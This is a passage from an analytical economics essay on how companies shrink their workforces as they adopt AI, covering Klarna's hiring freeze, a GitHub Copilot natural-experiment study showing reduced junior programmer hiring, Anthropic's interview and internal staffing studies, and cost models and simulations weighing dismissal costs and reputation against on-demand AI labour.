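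Klarna is therefore planning to shrink more slowly than departures would allow. If it could safely do without these people sooner, it could hire fewer replacements without harming its reputation. It does not plan to, which suggests that the technology, or the growth of the business, limits how fast it shrinks. Fear of bad publicity from a layoff would matter only if Klarna wanted to shrink by more than a fifth in a year.

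By May 2026, Klarna's revenue per employee was about four times its 2022 level and its headcount had halved since the beginning of 2022, according to City AM's *Klarna swings back to profit after delivering second $1bn quarter*. Revenue must then have roughly doubled, so growth contributed as much to the increase as the loss of staff did. A company with flat sales and the same loss of staff could have shown investors only a doubling of revenue per employee.

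### The work of 700 agents

In February 2024 Klarna made its best-known claim about AI, that its assistant, built with OpenAI, was doing the work of 700 full-time customer service agents (Hogg 2024, *Klarna froze hiring because of AI*). Most of these agents did not work for Klarna, which outsources its customer service and counts them in its annual report as workers in its supply chain. If a supplier let 700 of them go, Klarna's own headcount would not change.

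The claim and the freeze are thus largely separate, although the press usually reports them together. The fall from 5,527 employees to 2,795 was among Klarna's own office staff, such as engineers, managers and marketers.

The figure of 700 also measures the volume of work, not its quality. Klarna reported that the average time to resolve a customer's problem fell from 11 minutes to two. Some of that drop surely reflects faster service, since software can look up a refund faster than a person can. But some of it may reflect customers who gave up and ended the conversation early.

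In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had put too much weight on cost and that the quality of its service had suffered. He wanted customers always to be able to reach a person, and Klarna began a trial in which people would answer queries from home and choose their own hours, like Uber drivers. The reversal attracted wide coverage, much of it gleeful, but would probably have attracted very little if Klarna had not publicized the 700 agents so heavily.

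The mistake was otherwise inexpensive to correct, because Klarna had no dismissed employees to win back and could recruit people on flexible terms instead of restoring permanent jobs. Klarna (2026) reports spending $58 million on customer service and operations in the second quarter of 2026, up 14% from $51 million a year earlier. This increase is not good evidence that people have taken much of the work back from the AI, because the business was also growing and the category covers more than customer service.

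### The cost of shrinking and the cost of boasting

Siemiatkowski publicized Klarna's hiring freeze, although a freeze is supposed to be quiet. He announced it in 2023 and described it on television in 2024. He told Bloomberg that he wanted to show AI could do even a chief executive's job, saying, "Let's replace our jobs first." He also told Semafor that he checks other companies' headcounts on LinkedIn to see whether their chief executives are serious about AI.

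Klarna could not have hidden the fall in its headcount completely. It publishes the figure because it has listed bonds and, since September 2025, listed shares, and a reporter would eventually have noticed that half the staff had gone. But a falling number in an annual report is a small story. There was no day on which hundreds of people lost their jobs, and journalists had no large group of former employees to interview. Siemiatkowski himself made it a bigger story by saying that AI had replaced the need for the missing staff.

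He had a reason to do so, because Klarna was preparing to sell shares. In its filing, the company credited AI for the smaller workforce and told investors to expect further reductions. The story may have helped the sale, but the share price later fell from the $40 that investors paid in September 2025 to $13.36 at the close on 8 April 2026. Credit losses had risen and the company had made a net loss for 2025, so the fall is weak evidence of what investors thought of the freeze. It does suggest that a reputation for replacing people with AI is of little value to a lender whose losses are growing.

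The story also overstated AI's role. Siemiatkowski told Semafor that the losses Klarna was trying to cut came partly from his own overhiring. An overstaffed company would have needed to shrink even without AI. To the extent that overhiring explains the fall in headcount, Klarna accepted a bad reputation for replacing people with machines when it would have made the reductions anyway.

Staff may have minded the shrinking of the workforce itself. Klarna's average rating on Glassdoor fell from 3.8 stars in 2022 to 3.0 in 2024, according to FXC Intelligence. The drop of 0.8 is about six times the average drop that Martin found in the six months after a layoff. But it covers a longer period, which included the collapse in Klarna's valuation and perhaps the aftermath of the 2022 layoff. A freeze may also lower a rating by changing who is on staff, because new recruits tend to be enthusiastic and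 a company that has stopped hiring has few of them.

Klarna's own surveys look better, with overall satisfaction at 77% in 2024 and 78% in 2025. More than four-fifths of employees took part. People may be less frank with their employer than on an anonymous website, and the unhappiest employees had presumably left by then. Still, morale does not seem to have worsened in the third year of the freeze.

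Siemiatkowski tried to win goodwill by promising employees a share of the savings in their pay. Both the company and its staff can gain from this. If 100 people earn $60,000 each and 20 leave, the company can raise everyone else's pay by 10% and still cut its wage bill by 12%. The remaining staff then have a reason to help the AI succeed, at least until they start to worry about being among the next 20 to go. A company that lays people off can offer the same rise, but its staff have less reason to believe they will keep their jobs long enough to receive it.

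Klarna shrank and boasted at the same time, so this evidence doesn't cleanly separate the two effects on its reputation. The closest thing to a separate test is the 2025 row over customer service. Boasting caused that harm, because the row concerned a claim about AI rather than anyone's departure from Klarna. A company that kept quiet would have avoided the row and still had the smaller wage bill.

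### IBM and Wells Fargo

A few months before Klarna's freeze, IBM showed that a hiring announcement can make headlines even when nobody loses a job. In May 2023 its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Bloomberg that IBM would slow or suspend hiring for back-office roles such as human resources. About 26,000 people worked in such roles, and he said he could see AI and automation replacing 30% of them over five years. Newspapers reported that AI would take 7,800 jobs at IBM.

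Attrition of only 6.9% a year would meet that figure without a layoff. IBM was also still recruiting programmers and salespeople, so it had somewhere to move back-office staff. In 2025 Krishna told the *Wall Street Journal* that AI had taken over the work of a couple of hundred people in human resources, while IBM's total employment had grown. In a 2004 memo, IBM advised managers to hide the purpose of moving jobs abroad, but in 2023 its chief executive volunteered an estimate of the jobs AI could replace, perhaps because IBM sells AI to other companies and wanted to be seen using it.

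A company may lay people off even when many are leaving, because those who leave may not hold the jobs it wants to cut. If a bank wants fewer mortgage staff, for example, losing branch managers does not help. Charlie Scharf, the chief executive of Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, has told investors that it relies on attrition to shrink. Its workforce fell by about 23% in the five years to mid-2025, or roughly 5% a year. At the 17% attrition typical of American finance and insurance, the bank could have shrunk that much without dismissing anyone and still refilled about two-thirds of its vacancies. Yet it recorded nearly $1 billion in severance costs at the end of 2023 alone.

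### When everyone stops hiring

Most people who quit leave for another job. A single company can freeze hiring and rely on its rivals to take its staff, but if the rivals freeze hiring too, there are fewer jobs to leave for. Attrition then slows while more companies are depending on it.

Suppose a company normally loses 20% of its staff a year, 3% through retirement and the like and 17% through quits, and that quits fall in proportion to hiring elsewhere. About 40% of employers expect to cut their workforces as AI automates tasks, according to Fortune's report on Klarna's plans. If that many stopped hiring, attrition would fall to 13.2%, and the company would take 1.6 years instead of one to shrink by a fifth. If every employer stopped, attrition would be 3% and the same cut would take more than seven years. Fewer quits at one company would also mean fewer quits at others, because a person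 who stays in a job doesn't leave a vacancy for someone else to fill.

American figures fit the first part of this argument. At the peak in late 2021 and early 2022, about 3% of employees quit each month, and employers hired at a monthly rate of around 4.5%. Quits averaged 2.0% a month in 2025, and the hiring rate in October 2026 was 3.4%. A company with average turnover that stopped hiring would have shrunk by a fifth in about seven months at the peak and ten at the 2025 rate, counting other departures such as retirements.

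But employers have not made up the difference with layoffs, which were still close to a record low in October 2026. Either few employers are trying to shrink quickly, or attrition is still fast enough for those that are. Even at the 2025 rate, an average employer that hired nobody would shrink slightly faster than Klarna did.

Hiring freezes are also only one possible cause of low quits. During the pandemic recovery, employers short of staff offered large rises to people who switched jobs, and those offers have since become rarer. Homeowners with cheap mortgages are reluctant to move for work, older workers change jobs less often, and people worried about the economy or AI may prefer to keep a job they know. Low quits can also reduce hiring. If employers normally refill nine out of ten posts that people quit, 30 fewer quits mean 27 fewer hires, even without a hiring freeze.

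Klarna's attrition showed no sign of slowing in 2025, and the company could still meet its target if it did. At 10% attrition a year, Klarna could shrink from 3,000 employees to 2,000 in just under four years, provided it hired nobody. At 6%, that would take six and a half years, and it would miss its target without layoffs.

The companies most likely to reach this limit are those whose staff have few other places to work. An insurer that dominates a small town may lose only a few percent of its employees a year, because anyone who leaves has to move away or take a worse job. Layoffs would also cause the most anger in a town like that. The insurer cannot shrink quickly without being blamed, so fear of blame could slow its automation far more than it has slowed Klarna's.

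## GitHub Copilot at 5,414 companies: fewer hires, no rise in departures

Klarna's headcount fell about as fast as its normal attrition would predict, but nobody knows how many people it would have hired without AI. Estimating that requires many companies that got the same tool at different times, for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, found such a case in GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant that completes code and answers questions about it. They followed 5,414 companies from January 2021 to June 2025. Companies that adopted Copilot hired fewer technical staff, especially junior programmers, but there was no clear change in departures.

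The companies averaged about 8,300 employees and together employed 38% of American programmers. GitHub's licence records show when each one bought Copilot. The figures for hires and departures come from Revelio Labs, which compiles public professional profiles, mostly from LinkedIn. Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub and profits from Copilot. Microsoft might welcome the finding about departures but has less reason to welcome the one about junior programmers.

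### Contract dates as a natural experiment

A simple comparison of companies that bought Copilot with those that did not gives contradictory answers about AI's effect on employment. The buyers had hired unusually fast in 2021, and their hiring slowed sharply in 2022, before Copilot went on sale to companies in January 2023. Relative to other companies, their technical hiring after November 2022 was 10.1% lower than before. But their technical headcount was 6.7% higher, because they had kept the people they hired during the boom.

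The timing of GitHub's contract reviews allows a better comparison. All the companies already used GitHub to store and manage their code, and their contracts included regular reviews at which they adjusted the number of licences and considered new products. At a large company, lawyers, security specialists and buyers have to approve new software before programmers can install it. A contract review brings these people together anyway, so it is an easy time to adopt Copilot.

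Raymond and Dillon used the date of each company's first review after the launch, as listed in GitHub's records in December 2022. The review schedules predate Copilot, so companies had not chosen their dates around plans to hire fewer programmers. The dates were not completely random, because GitHub's salespeople earned more commission on bigger contracts and pursued the biggest customers early in the year. Companies with early reviews therefore tended to be larger, but they closely resembled companies with later reviews in other respects, such as hiring rates, departures and industry.

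The reviews led companies to adopt Copilot. In the months before a review, about 4% of companies without Copilot bought it each month, and the rate jumped in the month of the review. A year after its review, a company was about 19 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than if it had not yet been reviewed.

### From 7.6% to 29%

Suppose one company has its review in February 2023 and another in January 2024. For most of 2023, the second company's hiring helps to show what the first would have done without a review. Rising interest rates and other events that affect both companies equally cancel out. In simplified form, Raymond and Dillon estimated

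ln H = company effect + month effect + ρ,

where H is the number of technical workers a company hires in a month, and ρ is the change in ln H a given number of months after a review. The company effect allows for lasting differences between companies, and the month effect for changes that affect them all. Economists call this a staggered comparison, because companies pass their review dates at different times and those still waiting serve as the comparison group.

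Hiring began to fall about five months after a review. By the twelfth month it was down 7.6% (ρ = −0.079), with a margin of error running from a fall of about 14% to one of less than 1%.

This figure understates the effect of Copilot itself, because most reviews did not change whether a company had it a year later. Some companies would have bought it by then anyway, and others still had not. If reviews affect hiring only through Copilot, the whole fall must come from the roughly one company in five that bought it because of the review. The effect on those companies is therefore

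change in ln H after a review ÷ change in the share of companies with Copilot.

For monthly hiring this is −0.079 ÷ 0.193 = −0.41, or a fall of 34%. The same method gives a 29% fall in quarterly hiring, the figure Raymond and Dillon emphasise.

Before Copilot, the average company hired about 55 technical workers a quarter. A 29% fall reduces that to about 39. The difference of 16 hires is less than 0.2% of the company's workforce, so a journalist would have trouble making a story of it, and many employees would not notice.

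The 29% is much less certain than the 7.6% because it combines the errors in two estimates. Its margin of error runs from a fall of 61% to a rise of 9%, a range that includes no effect. The evidence that companies hired less after their reviews is better than the evidence about how much each adopter cut hiring.

Average technical hiring across the whole sample fell from about 55 to 39 a quarter between 2022 and 2024. Copilot cannot explain all of that decline, since only about half the companies had bought it by 2024. Raymond and Dillon calculate that it accounts for 10% to 51%. The highest figure assumes that Copilot reduced hiring just as much at companies that would have bought it without a review. Higher interest rates and a correction after overhiring during the pandemic may explain much of the rest.

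### How certain is the result for departures?

A year after a review, departures of technical staff were 2.9% higher than at companies still waiting for one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Raymond and Dillon conclude that these companies did not adjust through layoffs to any meaningful extent.

The data don't rule out the possibility that departures rose by more than hires fell. The average company hired 17.7 technical workers a month, so a fall of 7.6% means 1.35 fewer hires. The margin of error allows a rise in departures of up to about 12%, which would mean 1.8 more departures a month if 15 technical workers normally left. The best estimate is only about 0.4 more. For companies that bought Copilot because of a review, dividing the 2.9% by 0.193, as before, gives a rise of about 16%, with a much wider margin of error.

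The figure for departures also combines quits with layoffs, so it would not change if a company laid off ten programmers in a year when ten fewer than usual quit. It probably misses many contractors, because people who work for a supplier usually name the supplier as their employer.

A year after a review, companies had 1.6% fewer technical staff, although this too could be chance. The fall in hiring would by itself have reduced technical staff by about 2%, or 16 people out of 823, which is enough to explain the drop without hidden layoffs. Companies also advertised 14% fewer technical jobs, but each advertisement stayed up for about as long as before. They were therefore looking for fewer people, rather than having more trouble finding them.

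### Junior programmers

Hiring fell mainly for beginners in jobs that are largely coding. Raymond and Dillon used an AI model to score LinkedIn job descriptions by how much of the work was writing, testing, explaining or debugging code. The average was 47% for software engineers, the highest of eight technical roles, and 5% for design engineers, who mostly work on physical products. Junior hiring fell in the four roles with the most coding but not in the other four. Hiring of experienced staff did not follow this pattern.

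At companies that adopted Copilot because of a review, hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40%. Before Copilot, 72% of junior technical recruits started in one of the four coding-heavy roles, and Raymond and Dillon estimate that adoption reduced that share to 52%.

Hiring of experienced software engineers did not clearly change, but companies became choosier. The experienced engineers they hired had finished their first degrees 1.3 years earlier on average, and the share with a master's degree or doctorate was 4.7 percentage points higher. As with robots in German factories, young people entering the occupation seem to have borne most of the harm.

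### Budgets, freezes and accountants

Something other than Copilot might have reduced hiring after the reviews. For example, a company might review its software contracts at the same time of year as it sets its budget and hiring plans. Raymond and Dillon checked for this with placebo tests, which look for an effect where there should be none.

Raymond and Dillon first repeated the analysis with reviews that took place before Copilot went on sale, and found no effect on hiring or departures. This test is limited because it covers only the two quarters after each review, while the drop in hiring after Copilot's launch came mainly in the third and fourth. They reply that a budget cut should have begun to show within two quarters.

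Accountants provide a more convincing test. Nearly all the companies employed some, and a general freeze on office hiring, or other AI tools bought at the same time, should have reduced hiring of accountants too. But that hiring did not fall after a review. A cut to the whole technology budget is also an unlikely explanation, because it should have reduced hiring in technical roles with little coding. The results barely changed when Raymond and Dillon allowed companies of different sizes and in different industries to follow different trends, which matters because larger companies tended to have earlier reviews.

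Copilot is therefore the most likely cause of the fall in hiring, at least in large companies and with the tools of the time. Until mid-2025, it mostly suggested code to programmers, who stayed in charge. AI agents can now do many programming tasks on their own, so they may reduce hiring further or affect more experienced staff.

### What Anthropic's customers described

Interviews can give some idea of what managers were thinking, which hiring records do not show. *Working with AI*, Anthropic's study of 58 customers, drew on 66 interviews and found much the same pattern as the Copilot data. Two-thirds of the companies were hiring less because of AI, and about a third of the reductions came from leaving vacancies unfilled. Only two companies described anyone losing a job because AI had made it unnecessary. Ten were hiring more, mainly to introduce the AI tools, according to Neely.

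Some people lost work in other ways. Five companies got rid of employees who resisted AI, according to Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (2026), a Chinese account of the interviews. Nine reduced their use of contractors in areas such as software development, customer service and legal work. One financial company cut more than 100 offshore data and software contractors.

At least one company reduced its hiring plans before it knew how much work AI would save. It cut planned hiring of document reviewers by more than 90%, hoping an AI tool would double reviewers' output, but managers then struggled to persuade them to do twice as much work. Huxiu reports that some reviewers could finish a review in two minutes while others still took more than ten, and that managers considered offering gift cards to speed them up.

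The sample was not representative. Every company in it was paying for Claude, so the interviews missed any that had tried AI and given up. Interviewees were anonymous, which may have made them more candid about dismissals than people usually are with a supplier.

Anthropic also has an interest in the answer, because evidence that AI causes few layoffs may reassure customers and politicians. But its public statements about job losses have varied. Faisal notes that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in 2025 that AI could soon eliminate half of entry-level office jobs. In July 2026, Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics and one of the researchers behind the interviews, argued that AI had not materially raised American unemployment (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar bloodbath*).

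Executives at other companies have said similar things in public. According to Neely, ServiceNow's finance chief told investors in October 2026 that efficiency gains meant "we're able to not hire as many people". Telling investors this suggests that the company did not expect hiring fewer people to do it much harm.

### Payrolls, résumés and Danish records

Most studies of the wider labour market find that young people in jobs exposed to AI have done worse than others, but they disagree on whether AI is the reason. The best-known, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, uses American payroll records. According to the summary of its 2026 version in Rost and Stephany's *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026), employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell substantially in the most exposed occupations compared with less exposed ones, while experienced workers showed no such gap. The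 gap came mostly from weaker hiring, and Neely notes that Brynjolfsson and his colleagues leave open how much of it AI caused.

In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger used American résumés and job advertisements to compare companies that adopted generative AI with companies that did not. Junior employment fell at the adopters relative to the other companies, mainly because the adopters hired fewer juniors. This matches the Copilot result, but such comparisons can mislead because adopters' hiring may already have been following a different trend. In the Copilot sample, adopters' hiring had surged and then slowed before the tool went on sale.

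*Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, by Humlum and Vestergaard, found hardly any effect of AI chatbots on earnings or working hours in Denmark. This does not necessarily contradict the other studies. In the Copilot study, a fall in hiring had reduced technical headcount by less than 2% after a year, too little to distinguish from chance even with more than 5,000 companies. A study of everyone's pay and hours could easily miss an effect that small, especially if young people who do not get one job soon find another.

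An earlier Anthropic analysis also found that Americans aged 22 to 25 were about 14% less likely than in 2022 to start a job in occupations highly exposed to AI, but that unemployment in those occupations had not yet clearly risen, according to City AM's *Anthropic: AI hasn’t caused job losses yet, but hiring is slowing*. The fall in hiring was of borderline statistical significance.

Other trends may account for part of these patterns. Many jobs that AI can do can also be done from home, and Rost and Stephany cite research in which the link between AI and junior hiring weakened once researchers allowed for this. They also cite a German study that attributes young workers' difficulties mainly to the recession, and a study of 110 economies in which job advertisements fell in occupations exposed to AI, but not significantly more for junior than for senior staff. The Copilot study is less vulnerable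 to these objections because it compares similar companies in the same month. However, it covers only one occupation group and one product.

### Why companies might cut hiring first anyway

The Copilot study and the interviews show that companies adjusted mostly by hiring fewer people, but not that managers did this to protect their companies' reputations. Several ordinary business reasons would lead to the same pattern.

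The simplest explanation is that the companies didn't need layoffs. The average company hired 55 technical workers a quarter before Copilot and could have stopped hiring entirely before it had to dismiss anyone. It still hired about 39. Even a fall of 61%, at the edge of the margin of error, would have left it hiring more than 20. A company that could make cuts this size by hiring less had little reason to lay anyone off, even if layoffs would not have hurt its reputation. Copilot's adoption was therefore a weak test of whether the reputational damage from layoffs restrains automation, except perhaps at a few companies that had been hiring hardly anyone.

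Companies may also need fewer beginners. Junior programmers often write self-contained pieces of code that a colleague can specify and check, which suits a tool like Copilot. Experienced engineers combine coding with design and responsibility for a whole system. Rost and Stephany tested whether managers think this way in a survey of 1,435 German companies in the summer of 2026. Each manager imagined a lasting need for more capacity. A random half read that the work was standardised, and the rest read that it required judgement and knowledge of the context. The second group was 0.54 points less willing, on a five-point scale, to use AI instead of hiring a beginner.

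Companies that need fewer beginners will hire fewer of them, and training costs can explain why they keep the ones they already have. Suppose a junior programmer earns $100,000 a year, costs $30,000 to recruit and train, and stays for three years. Hiring her is worthwhile only if she produces more than $110,000 a year. Once the company has trained her, it gains by keeping her as long as she produces more than $100,000 a year. If AI reduces the value of her work to $105,000, the company will stop hiring junior programmers but have no reason to dismiss her.

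Uncertainty about AI is a further reason to hire less, because a company can usually put off a hire more cheaply than it can reverse one. Let s be the profit from having someone in a post for one year, and q the chance that AI will make the post unnecessary by the end of that year. Let h be the cost of recruiting and training someone, c the legal cost of a dismissal and b the blame for it. If the company waits a year, it loses s, but it avoids the other costs if the post turns out to be unnecessary. Ignoring interest, waiting is better if

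s < q(h + c + b).

Suppose filling the post would bring in $10,000 a year, and recruitment and training would cost $30,000. If there is a 50% chance that AI will make the post unnecessary, the company should wait even if dismissals cost nothing and nobody would blame it, because the expected loss on recruitment and training is $15,000, which is more than $10,000. If the chance is 20%, the company should hire now unless the legal cost of a dismissal and the cost of the blame together exceed $20,000. Fear of blame can therefore change the decision. But the calculation always adds blame to the costs of hiring and dismissal, so data on hires and departures alone cannot show whether managers were avoiding blame, severance pay or wasted training.

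Waiting can reduce hiring even when the AI disappoints. Raymond and Dillon acknowledge that they cannot tell how much companies were responding to the work Copilot had saved and how much to what managers expected from it.

### How to test for reputation

Researchers could look for the effect of reputation by combining the Copilot study's contract dates with the French study's measure of visibility. They would divide companies into those that provide a large share of the jobs around their headquarters and those that provide few, and estimate the effect of a new AI tool on each group. Visible companies should then differ from less visible ones as follows:

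| Effect of reputation | Hiring at visible companies | Layoffs at visible companies | Technical headcount at visible companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Falls as much | Rise as much | Falls as much |
| Shifts the cuts from incumbents to entrants | Falls more | Rise less | Falls as much |
| Slows automation | Falls no more | Rise less | Falls less |

Researchers would need the headcount column to distinguish slower automation from automation through reduced hiring. They would also need to separate layoffs from quits. In the United States, they could use the notices that larger employers must file before mass layoffs, though these would miss small cuts.

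Visible companies differ in other ways, however. The largest employer in a small town, for example, probably has fewer quits and may find it harder to recruit specialists. Comparing sites within the same company would partly solve this problem. Companies that buy Copilot generally provide it to most of their technical staff, so programmers near headquarters and far from it get the same tool. If companies fear local blame, they would be expected to lay off fewer programmers near headquarters than elsewhere.

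Raymond and Dillon made a rough comparison of this kind. Citing the French study, they point out that companies may cut hiring more readily outside their home country, where they have less reason to worry about their reputations. At 4,509 companies with staff in India, technical hiring a year after a review was down by about 6% in India and 3% in the home country. But the margin of error for India runs from a 35% fall to a 36% rise, so the comparison is too imprecise to show whether hiring fell more there. Even a clear difference could have another cause, because offshore teams may do more of the routine coding that AI can take over.

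A full test would need far more data. If researchers split the 5,414 companies into two equal groups, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about twice that on the overall result. Hiring in the two groups would have to differ by about 15%, twice the fall that Raymond and Dillon found, before chance became an unlikely explanation.

The test would also need a technology that makes some companies want to cut jobs faster than people leave. With Copilot, both visible and obscure companies could adjust by hiring less, so neither would have much reason for layoffs, and researchers would learn little about reputation by comparing them. More capable AI agents may suit the test better. Suppliers often sell new AI products through existing contracts with regular reviews, so researchers could use the same method again.

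A survey experiment would be quicker. Researchers could give managers the same surplus of staff and the same severance costs, and vary whether the local newspaper would report the layoffs, so that only b differs. But managers spending imaginary money may worry less about bad publicity than they would in their own town, or may not want to admit that it affects them.

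## AI agents as labour that can be bought and stopped at will

A company that bought Copilot still needed a programmer for every licence, but an AI agent can do a whole task, such as checking an insurance claim. A company that pays for agents by use is buying work, and it can buy a lot one week and none the next.

### Employees, temps, machines and agents

On-demand AI labour differs from the older ways of getting work done mainly in what the company pays for and how easily it can stop:

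| | Employee | Temp | Machine the company owns | On-demand AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the company pays for | Time, busy or not | Hours, at a markup | The machine, up front | Each use |
| Time to start | Weeks or months | Days | Months | Minutes, after the first set-up |
| Cost of stopping | Severance, procedure, reputation | Little | Whatever the company cannot recover by selling it | None beyond any minimum in the contract |
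| Who notices | The worker, colleagues and, if many go, the press | The worker and the agency | Mostly accountants | The supplier |

Paying for AI only when it is used can make it worthwhile even at a higher hourly price than an employee's. An employee who costs $40 an hour but has work only three-quarters of the time costs $53 per hour of work. Temps offer some of the same flexibility, but unlike AI agents, they can lose their income and their homes when a company stops using them. Japanese manufacturers found in 2009 that the public could come to sympathise with temps.

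The first set-up can take much longer than a few minutes because the company has to approve the software, connect it to its records and test it. Stopping also becomes harder once the company has no staff left who can do the work. If the supplier then raises its price, the company must pay more or recruit and train people again.

### A contract that may not be renewed

Suppose a company wins a contract to process a million forms in a year, with a 50% chance that the customer will renew it for a second year. After the second year, the company expects to have other work for its staff. It could hire 100 people, each paid $50,000 a year to process 10,000 forms, or $5 a form. AI would cost $6 a form, but the company would pay nothing if the forms stopped coming.

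Let w be a year's pay, n the number of forms one person processes in a year, p the chance of renewal, F the full cost of dismissing someone, and a the price of AI per form. The expected cost of each post over the two years is

- with an employee: (1 + p)w + (1 − p)F
- with AI: (1 + p)na

so AI is cheaper if

a < w/n + (1 − p)F / ((1 + p)n).

For the whole contract, this gives:

| Cost of dismissing each person | Expected cost with staff | Expected cost with AI at $6 a form | Price per form below which AI is cheaper |
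|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $7.5 million | $9 million | $5.00 |
| $20,000 | $8.5 million | $9 million | $5.67 |
| $40,000 | $9.5 million | $9 million | $6.33 |

If laying workers off would cost $20,000 per person in severance and procedure, the company hires them. If a mass layoff would also cost it $20,000 per person in lost reputation, it buys the AI instead, even though AI costs 20% more per form. The company then avoids a layoff because it never creates the 100 jobs.

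This effect is limited because the company could keep its staff idle for the second year at $50,000 each. It would never pay more than that to dismiss each of them, and so would never pay more than $6.67 a form for AI. The effect also depends on uncertainty, because dismissal costs would not matter if the customer were certain to renew. Economists have also studied this combination outside automation. *Measuring Macroeconomic Uncertainty* (2020), for example, examines dismissal costs as one way uncertainty affects the labour market.

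Reputation matters here mostly because the company would be dismissing 100 people at once. If it hired only one person and later dismissed them, few outsiders would notice, though severance and procedure would cost as much per person. Fear of blame should therefore favour AI most when a company would otherwise hire many people, or when it is well known locally.

But the same dismissal cost protects people the company already employs. Suppose it has hired the 100 people, the customer has committed to two more years, and the price of AI falls to $3.50 a form. Replacing an employee would save $15,000 a year, or $30,000 over the two years. The company would replace the employee if a dismissal cost $20,000, but not if it cost $40,000. A high dismissal cost can therefore lead a company to choose expensive AI over new staff, and later to keep its existing staff when AI has become cheap.

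### A simulated labour market

*Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026) explores how many jobs dismissal costs would save across a whole labour market, using a simulation in which AI systems compete with people for jobs. It has 300 people and 25 firms, and each firm starts with eight positions. In every period some workers leave, firms open or close positions, people and AI systems apply, and firms hire the cheapest adequate applicant. People take time to find openings, whereas each AI system without a position applies to five firms per period, and another AI system is always available.

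Firms can also replace the people they employ. A firm dismisses someone if an adequate AI system is available and

12(w − a) > F,

where w is now the wage per period, a is the cost of the AI per period, and F is the dismissal cost. If the wage is 1 and AI costs 0.7, a replacement saves 3.6 over 12 periods. Fofanah's standard dismissal cost of 2 is too low to prevent it. A cost of 8 prevents every such dismissal, so it works as a ban.

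Fofanah ran each version 30 times and compared it with matching runs without AI. When AI cost 70% of the wage, 12.2 fewer people had jobs on average (margin of error 10.5 to 13.9). When Fofanah banned dismissals, AI still reduced employment by 5.0 people, because it took openings that people would otherwise have filled. In this setting, blocking layoffs prevents 7.2 of the 12.2 job losses, or about three-fifths, and the rest occur through hiring.

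The ban saves far fewer jobs than the number of dismissals it prevents. Without it, firms dismissed about 22 people per run, but about 18 of them had other jobs at the end. Their return to the job market also made it harder for other people to find work.

More people lost out as AI became more expensive, although dismissals stopped:

| Cost of AI, as a share of the wage | Dismissals per run | Fewer people in work |
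|---|---|---|
| 70% | 22 | 12.2 |
| 80% | 22 | 20.9 |
| 90% | 0 | 22.4 |
| 100% | 0 | 27.7 |

Cheap AI makes it profitable for firms to expand, and people get some of the new positions. Firms ended up with 312 positions when AI cost 70% of the wage, compared with 277 when it cost as much as a person. At equal cost, a firm always prefers a human applicant, but AI still fills many openings because it is available sooner and more reliably. Counting layoffs would show no effect from AI in the version of this market where the most people lost out.

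### Which assumptions matter

The result depends heavily on how much more customers buy when prices fall. In the standard version, a 1% price cut raises a firm's sales by 2%. If the same cut raises sales by only 1.5%, firms have less reason to expand, and AI eliminates 21.6 jobs. A ban on dismissals then prevents only 8.6 of those losses, or two-fifths. If the cut raises sales by 4%, AI eliminates only 2.2 jobs in total. The three-fifths figure is therefore specific to one set of assumptions, and Fofanah stresses that the simulation illustrates a mechanism and does not estimate anything about real markets.

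Some assumptions make it easy for AI to displace people. Even without AI, firms offer only about 250 positions for 300 people, so at least a sixth of the people are always out of work. Wages are fixed, so nobody can compete by accepting lower pay. An AI system also needs nobody to supervise it.

Other assumptions may lead the simulation to understate the losses. Fofanah treats hiring an AI system and buying software as the same event, so the AI occupies a position much as an employee does. Demand in the simulation does not fluctuate unpredictably, which removes a main advantage of labour that a company can stop at any time. Firms also choose recruits by their cost per period, ignoring the possible cost of dismissing them later. In the example of the forms, that future cost led the company to choose AI. If the simulated managers looked ahead in the same way, a ban on dismissals would discourage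 them from hiring people, and more than 5.0 jobs might be lost despite the ban.

The dismissal rule also suggests that reputation might restrain automation less as AI gets cheaper. If AI cost 70% of the wage, a reputational cost of slightly more than 1.6 per dismissal, added to the standard cost of 2, would stop all replacements. If AI cost 30% of the wage, each replacement would save 8.4, so even a total dismissal cost of 8 would not prevent it.

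### Agents and employees at Anthropic

Wilmers and colleagues combined employment records, data on AI use, surveys and interviews in Anthropic's study of its own staff. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that agents' total working hours overtook employees' in March 2026. In August, there were six agent hours for every human hour, excluding agents that ran entirely on their own.

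A ratio of six agent hours to one employee hour means 240 agent hours a week for each employee on a 40-hour week. A week has 168 hours, so the average employee must sometimes have had more than one agent running at once. But an agent hour is not equivalent to an hour of human work. The count excludes only waits longer than 30 minutes, according to Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026), so it may include a good deal of idle time. Agents spent 80% of their sessions' elapsed time waiting for a person to respond.

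Between early 2025 and mid-2026, the junior share of Anthropic's technical hires fell from 27% to 9%, and the junior share of its technical staff fell from 21% to 14%. The company tripled in size in a year, and the number of technical staff it hired kept growing. In an April 2026 survey, roughly one in three managers of machine-learning teams and one in five managers of software teams told the company that AI had reduced their hiring, presumably compared with what it would have been without AI.

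The number of junior technical staff probably still rose. Token Runner reports that technical staff fell from 61% to 56% of the company. With these shares, a company that grew from 1,000 people to 3,000 would have gone from about 128 junior technical employees to about 235. The number of juniors hired is less clear. Their share of technical hires fell by two-thirds, so Anthropic would have had to triple its technical hiring to recruit as many as before.

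Anthropic's existing employees changed jobs within the company. A team that had written short texts for its website started using AI for this in the spring, then moved on to writing prompts and tests for Claude. Employees with at least a year at the company were 50% more likely to change departments in a given month in 2026 than in 2025. The company's rapid growth must have made these moves easier.

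Anthropic also tracks which jobs are at risk so it can move people before AI takes over their work. Wilmers and colleagues acknowledge that none of this helps with the slowdown in junior hiring: "Employment protections for incumbents will not benefit those not hired to begin with."

Anthropic kept its clerical staff small partly by using agents and automated reviews and partly by outsourcing support requests, according to Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026), a Chinese account of the study.

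### Human attention and other doubts

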